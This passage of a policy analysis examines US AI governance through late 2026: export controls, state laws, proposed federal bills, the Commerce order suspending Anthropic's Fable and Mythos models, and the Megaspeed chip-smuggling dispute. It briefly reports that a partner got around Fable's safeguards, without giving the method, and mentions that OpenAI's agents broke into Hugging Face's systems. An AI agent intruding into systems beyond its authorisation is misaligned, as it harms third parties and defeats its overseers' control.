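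Officials based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The Diffusion Rule also made foreign buyers' access to large clusters depend on safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Trump abandoned that rule as well but kept the older controls on China. Cost to industry does not explain which policies he kept, since reporting a training run costs a developer far less than the China controls have cost Nvidia in lost sales.

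### State laws and attempts to override them

States began to adopt AI rules that the federal government had not, and Trump and his allies in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a provision that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

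California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed a bill that requires incident reports, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). California's law applies to developers wherever their chips are, so a San Francisco company could not avoid it by training in Texas. None of the three states limits how much compute a developer may use.

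### Voluntary federal testing in 2026

The administration became more cautious in 2026. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails to beat China.

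At the start of June, Trump signed an order on frontier models, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Graylin and Rosenwasser summarise it as a voluntary 30-day review of a model's hacking abilities before release, and note that it disclaims any licensing. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the next day (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan bill in draft.

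Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline but kept it secret, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that a company outside the briefings might have to decide whether to take part without having read the terms. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how demanding the reviews are.

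On 24 September, the day of the Washington summit, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi Jinping was more open to limits and said that AI must remain "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit*, 2026). Five days later, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

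Clark (2026) reports in *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* that by early October Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead the government's work on AI. The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, American developers have no binding federal duty to report a large training run or to let anyone test the model. The administration does influence the release of models in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that mandatory approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But no federal rule limits how much compute American developers may use to train a model.

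The same developer may have firmer obligations in Europe. Training on the Texas cluster would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four and a half days. If the developer then offered the model in Europe, the AI Act's duties on testing and incident reporting would apply. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers depend on access to the European market, so they would not cover a model the developer used only inside its American offices.

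Members of Congress have proposed three federal laws that would go further than the voluntary system. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Distinctive power |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act (Trahan)** | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
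| **MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff)** | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| **SAFE AI Act (draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy)** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow and on the inputs to development |

Compute is one of the main inputs to AI development, so the SAFE AI Act could give officials a direct way to limit American training runs. Officials could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would grow about elevenfold in that time.

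None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable political shift. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, however, Londono (2026) expects the administration, which still prefers light regulation, to veto strict legislation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, and only one of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor.

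### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei wants stricter rules at home without loosening controls abroad. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, in June 2026 he endorsed binding tests before release, with government power to block unsafe models. His November essay proposes legislation covering five areas: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development of frontier models. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

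These waits could use up much of the American lead. If two such models appeared in a year and each required a 90-day wait, the delays would total about six months, compared with an average lead of seven months over Chinese models. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because developers could do other work in the meantime.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge has some basis. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the speed limit. It has also brought in outside evaluators, so it would have less to change than its competitors. Large companies can also afford lawyers and safety staff that a start-up cannot.

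But legislators can exempt small companies, as California did by applying its strictest requirements only to companies above a revenue threshold. A government that could block risky training could also block Anthropic's. Sacks's objection is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing the standards, but it does not show that the dangers are exaggerated or that an independent agency would write bad rules.

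*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proposals were received coolly outside the company. That may be true of those specific proposals, but several of the same ideas appear in the new bills.

### What the gap shows about motive

The critics argue that a government worried about dangerous models would restrict every developer able to build one. The US government withholds compute from Chinese developers but places no limit on American ones, so the critics conclude that preventing catastrophe is not its main aim. That conclusion fits the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which described America as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026).

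The gap between export controls and domestic rules is, by itself, limited evidence that officials worry more about Chinese developers than American ones, because officials can change export controls much more easily than domestic law. Congress has exempted these controls from the usual requirement to seek public comment first, so the January 2026 rule took effect immediately. A domestic licensing system would probably need a new statute. A president equally worried about American and Chinese developers might therefore act sooner against the Chinese ones.

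This explanation does not cover Trump's revocation of the 2023 order or his campaign against state laws. He could have left the order and the state laws alone with no effort. Those decisions are better evidence of his priorities than the lack of a federal statute, since Biden did not secure one either.

Critics also overstate how strict the controls abroad have been. In 2025 and early 2026, the administration ended reporting requirements at home and allowed sales of H20 and H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. A government focused only on denying China compute would not have made these changes, so the commercial rationale explains them better.

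#### Different dangers

Defenders of the gap argue that American and Chinese developers pose different dangers. An American court can make a company in Texas hand over its records or compensate its victims, but it has little power over a laboratory in Shanghai. American companies are also unlikely to build weapons for the Chinese army, which is a good military reason to treat the two differently.

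It does much less to justify having no rules against accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without help from a foreign government, and if a similar failure killed millions of people, compensation afterward would be of little use.

#### Voluntary action

Another defence is that American companies already take precautions voluntarily, so the government does not need to compel them. Companies can adopt voluntary measures quickly and revise them as they learn. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a company's safety measures to compete for staff and customers. But he also acknowledges that competition pushes companies to take fewer precautions, and his call for legislation implies that voluntary measures are not enough.

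Officials trust Chinese companies that buy chips less than they trust domestic AI developers. If certificates and independent checks are worthwhile for a chip sale, it is hard to see why a developer's own word should be enough for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

#### A lead first

Some defenders of export controls accept that domestic limits may eventually be necessary but want to secure the American lead first. On this view, domestic rules would waste the time gained by the controls. The race models support this argument only if the leader eventually slows down.

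Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the assumption that China would race ahead unregulated. They point out that developers there must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a generative AI service to the public, and that more than 700 large models had completed the process by the end of 2025. They also argue that China would not have turned down Nvidia's H200 chip if it were racing regardless of the consequences.

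Their evidence shows that regulation has not stopped China's industry from growing quickly. It is weaker evidence that China is cautious about catastrophe, because the Chinese assessments cover political content as well as safety, and Beijing may be refusing American chips to win a longer race with its own chips. They also write that the gap between the United States and China has narrowed under the chip controls, but Epoch AI's measurements show that it has stayed roughly the same.

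### Conduct that would separate the motives

Each rationale predicts different behaviour in situations that officials have faced or may face soon.

| Situation | Safety rationale | National-security rationale | Commercial rationale | Conduct so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A Chinese buyer offers to have its models tested** | Consider easing the controls | Refuse anyway | Sell, with or without tests | Sales of the H200 allowed without tests of models |
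| **An American model's safeguards may have failed** | Restrict it for everyone | Keep it from foreigners | Leave it on sale | Foreigners barred from two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| **An American developer skips its promised audit** | Compel the audit | Act if a rival could benefit | Leave it alone | No case yet |
| **The American lead doubles** | Use some of it to slow down | Keep extending it | Sell more chips abroad | No case yet |

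The first two rows are evidence against safety being the main motive, but a mixture of aims could also produce this record. The last row would test the defence that a lead must come before domestic limits. Supporters of that defence could make the test fairer by saying in advance how large a lead would be enough. If they don't, they could postpone domestic limits indefinitely, and nobody could distinguish their position from a wish to stay as far ahead as possible.

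The 31 December auditor deadline will provide an earlier test. If officials do nothing when a developer misses it, they can no longer credibly present voluntary commitments as a substitute for law. A veto of the SAFE AI Act would be harder to interpret, because the act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. A president might accept its safety tests and still veto the bill over liability.

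## The agencies that hold the authority

Federal officials are known to have forced an American developer to withdraw a frontier model only once, in June 2026, using an export control. Until Congress passes an AI law, much of the government's power to cut off access to AI, at home and abroad, therefore lies with the Commerce Department and its export-control bureau, BIS.

### Who decides

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need an export licence, and for which destinations and users. The "deemed export" rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen, even within the United States, as an export to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent US resident.

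Under a 1995 executive order, the Defense, State and Energy departments may review any licence application submitted to BIS, and each has 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, a Commerce official chairs a committee that tries to settle the dispute. A department that objects to the result can appeal to more senior committees and finally to the president. Commerce and the same three departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, also decide which companies go on the Entity List. They can add a company by majority vote, but removing one requires a unanimous vote.

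The act exempts most of this work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. BIS can therefore issue a rule without first asking for comments, and a company can't make the usual argument in court that the agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence. The company can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

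BIS can move even faster with an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it needs a licence from then on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need formal approval from Defense, State or Energy, according to S&P Global (2026).

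BIS is small for an agency with worldwide responsibilities, with fewer than 600 employees in recent years. At the July hearing, Kessler was seeking to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. A lack of money probably doesn't explain the gap, because the bureau had added hundreds of companies in 2024.

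### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave a smaller group access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even one of its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

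The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, which came from David Sacks. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that officials used the export control only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

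Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. Someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It added that no developer could make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

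*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) includes a third explanation. According to a report based on a single source, officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. When members of Congress asked Kessler about a reported call from Amazon's chief executive to the White House, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was responsible for such evaluations. The department did not publish one with the order, so outsiders cannot tell which account is most accurate.

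These explanations fit different rationales. If Fable's safeguards had failed, the model was dangerous in anyone's hands, which is a safety concern. If a Chinese group was copying Mythos, the concern was national security. The order restricted only foreigners, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. Because it could not, the side effect was a worldwide shutdown, which the safety rationale would have called for.

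On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing selected American partners to use Mythos, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The letter did not restore access to Fable. Four days later he relaxed the controls further, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter from Lutnick described by DW. Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

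These are reasonable safety conditions, but they apply only to Anthropic, and the Commerce Department, which negotiated them in private, will also judge whether the company has met them. The department had gained influence over future models through a disagreement about one flaw.

The order also put pressure on other developers. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for testing new models. OpenAI's delay of the full release of GPT-5.6 was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen how the order affected a competitor.

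### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the order. The 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a BIS regulation allows "is informed" letters when goods might reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person.

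It is also doubtful that someone who types a question into a chatbot has received an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might have been needed to fix the flaw.

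The government could argue instead that certain answers are controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to use restricted hacking tools. That might justify blocking those answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, officials would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers. The two sides disagree about whether the filters can.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access to a model might amount to receiving its technology if a foreign laboratory can reproduce the model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software. Giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could, with considerable effort, work out much of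 its source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not turn the use of a model into an export. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code, but the regulations set no threshold for how easy copying has to be.

BIS's earlier opinions on cloud services also count against the order, because the bureau did not treat remote use as an export unless the user received the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The bureau's November rule on data centres avoids this problem by controlling the supply of chips.

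Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce relaxed the restrictions a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether they were lawful. The department could then use the same legal theory again.

### Allies and critics

Woodward and Rogoyski say that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts. They argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, so a country that depends on American models has a security weakness even if it is on good terms with the United States.

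James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, calls the ban irrelevant because other countries have comparable hacking abilities. He expects European and Asian customers to look for more dependable suppliers, and points out that no government can suddenly withdraw an open model. He gives no figures showing that customers have left. If they do leave, the order could make dangerous AI harder to control, because more people would be using models that nobody can switch off.

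Lewis also argued that AI, unlike missiles or chemical weapons, had caused no serious real-world harm that could justify such a control. That argument is harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that inspectors can trace by serial number. In June, however, Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint, and the order took effect within hours. The objection is much stronger for a model whose developer has published the weights. A letter to Z.ai would not remove GLM-5.3 from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

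Some critics suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had named the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This does not prove retaliation, because officials may have had evidence about Fable that they lacked about its competitors. If Commerce had published its standard, outsiders could have applied it to GPT-5.5 and checked whether the department had treated Anthropic differently.

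### Licences that raise revenue

Export licences have also become a source of government income. Trump announced that the government would take 15 per cent of Nvidia's H20 sales to China and 25 per cent of its H200 sales there. The 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Collecting the H200 share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States may help the government avoid both prohibitions.

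The sums could be large compared with the bureau's budget. If Chinese companies had bought all of the roughly 750,000 H200s that officials cleared, at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the government's share would have been

0.25 × 750,000 × $30,000 ≈ $5.6 billion,

or about 46 times the $122 million that BIS had for enforcement. Very few of the chips reached China, so the actual revenue is probably far smaller.

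The payment gives the government a financial reason to approve a sale, even though it does not make the chip less useful to a weapons laboratory. American drug companies also pay their regulator, but they owe the application fee whether or not it approves the drug. The government earns nothing from an H200 sale if officials refuse the licence. The money goes to the Treasury rather than to BIS, so licensing officers do not benefit, but they work for political leaders who have presented the revenue as an achievement.

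### The dispute over Megaspeed

In 2024, Commerce investigators began examining Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) summarises the New York Times's reporting on the inquiry, which relied mostly on unnamed officials. Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said Kessler had given permission. The department then stopped its inquiry, according to the Times account cited in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Justice Department later requested the case and took it over. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and prosecutors have announced no charges.

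Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce since the autumn of 2025 to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Their sources said Lutnick resisted because he feared the listing would escalate the trade war with China. They also described Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronting Lutnick about it at a White House meeting two days after the midterm elections. A Commerce spokesperson denied that this conversation took place.

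On 13 November, Bessent confirmed the disagreement, telling CNBC that the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) calls this an unusually public rebuke. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November amid scrutiny of the company's ties to Megaspeed.

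The formal voting rules help explain how Commerce could hold out. The Trade Representative has no vote on the committee, and Bessent did not mention the Energy Department. Defense and State would have had two of four votes, one short of a majority. With the Treasury also voting on their side, they would have had a majority of three out of five. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so even a majority needs Commerce's cooperation.

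Ten days after Bessent's interview, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips, but did not say that they had diverted any (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Nvidia and other American suppliers now need a licence to sell Megaspeed their technology (Bonifacic, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, 2026). New evidence may have persuaded the committee, but by then Lutnick was also under intense public pressure.

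Bessent's own position was unclear. In his complaint about Commerce, he said Trump had made clear that China should not receive any Nvidia chips above the H100, but Trump had approved H200 sales eleven months earlier. On 20 November, just back from the Shenzhen summit and before BIS had acted on Megaspeed, Bessent said the proper restrictions were already in place, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

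Much depends on the Commerce secretary. Lutnick could stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models with one letter and no formal vote, while Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for about a year after officials elsewhere began pressing for action. In both cases, the law only required the department to identify a risk. If the unnamed officials are right about Lutnick's reasons, he delayed action against a suspected smuggler to protect trade talks. A control meant to prevent a catastrophe could go unenforced for the same reason if the officials responsible for it were also bargaining with China over rare earths.

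### What export officials have to consider

The 2018 act directs officials to consider other countries' military potential and the effect of controls on the American economy, and calls for the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. It also lists dangers such as weapons proliferation, terrorism and deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. The danger of hackers using Fable fits that list fairly well, but the act does not require officials to consider whether an American developer might lose control of its own model.

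The bureau also has little experience judging AI models. Hoefer describes two ways to decide when a model is dangerous enough to control. Officials can ask whether it gives an attacker abilities that other available models do not, or restrict any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. The first test leads to fewer controls but requires detailed, current knowledge of models around the world. The second is easier to apply but would restrict nearly every frontier model. Hoefer therefore expects agencies that lack expertise to come to favour the broader test.

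A serious argument for the broader test is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may act too late. Hoefer's main complaint is that the government is choosing between these tests case by case, without saying which it is using.

Commerce was justified in keeping the way around Fable's safeguards secret, because publishing it would help anyone who wanted to misuse Fable. But it could still have published its legal grounds and the standard it applied. The public learned the legal grounds only when Bloomberg obtained the letter four days later. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies rather than through rules that apply to everyone.

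### Other possible owners

A different agency could hold the power to restrict models or compute.

| | Legal power today | Knowledge of AI models | Duty to consider accidents | Whom it could restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BIS** | Yes, and it can act within hours | Limited, so it relies on CAISI | None in the 2018 act | Foreign buyers, and US developers with foreign users or staff |
| **CAISI** | None. It tests models by agreement. | The most of any existing candidate | Up to its leaders | Nobody, without a new law |
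| **A US AI regulator** | None until Congress acts | It would have to recruit experts | Congress could impose one | Developers in the United States |
| **An international body** | None until countries sign a treaty | It would need experts from several countries | A treaty could impose one | Member states, perhaps including the United States |

CAISI seems the obvious choice, since it already tests frontier models before release and has examined what some can do with their safeguards removed. But developers give it access to their models voluntarily, and they might be less open if the same staff could ban their products. In American aviation, one agency investigates accidents, while another writes the rules and can ground aircraft. CAISI could similarly make technical findings and let a regulator decide on restrictions, provided the law specified which findings should lead to which restrictions.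 Hoefer notes that no published standard specifies this yet.

A new American regulator could have a clear duty to prevent accidents and could apply the same rules to every developer. However, all three bills now in Congress would put it in the Commerce Department, where BIS and CAISI already are. It would have different legal duties from theirs but might answer to the same secretary. Congress could give it more independence by requiring it to publish its reasons and by letting companies and members of the public challenge its decisions in court.

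An international body is the only candidate that could restrain the United States as well as China, and users in allied countries would have more reason to trust it. It is also the furthest from being set up. Even if a treaty created it, it would depend on governments to enforce its decisions, and the governments with the most compute would have the most to lose.

The case for BIS is mainly practical. The bureau already exists, companies obey its orders, and it has shown that it can get a model withdrawn the same day. A new regulator would need a statute, a budget and staff before it could do that reliably. If a developer released a model this winter that helped novices make a pathogen, officials could use the bureau's powers immediately, and even people who distrust the bureau would probably want them to.

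Congress could keep that emergency power and limit how officials use it. Rozenshtein wants legislators to set standards and a defined process. Days before the June letter, Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous models, and he also asked for protection against political favouritism. For example, a letter could expire after 30 days unless CAISI published a finding to support it and the other departments agreed. The government could still act within hours, because these checks would come afterwards. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also place dangerous models in an existing category for newly controlled technologies and publish the technical thresholds, so that developers would know which models were covered.

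But better procedures would not extend BIS's jurisdiction. If an American company trained a dangerous model and let only its American staff use it, nothing would be exported, and BIS would have no clear authority to stop it.
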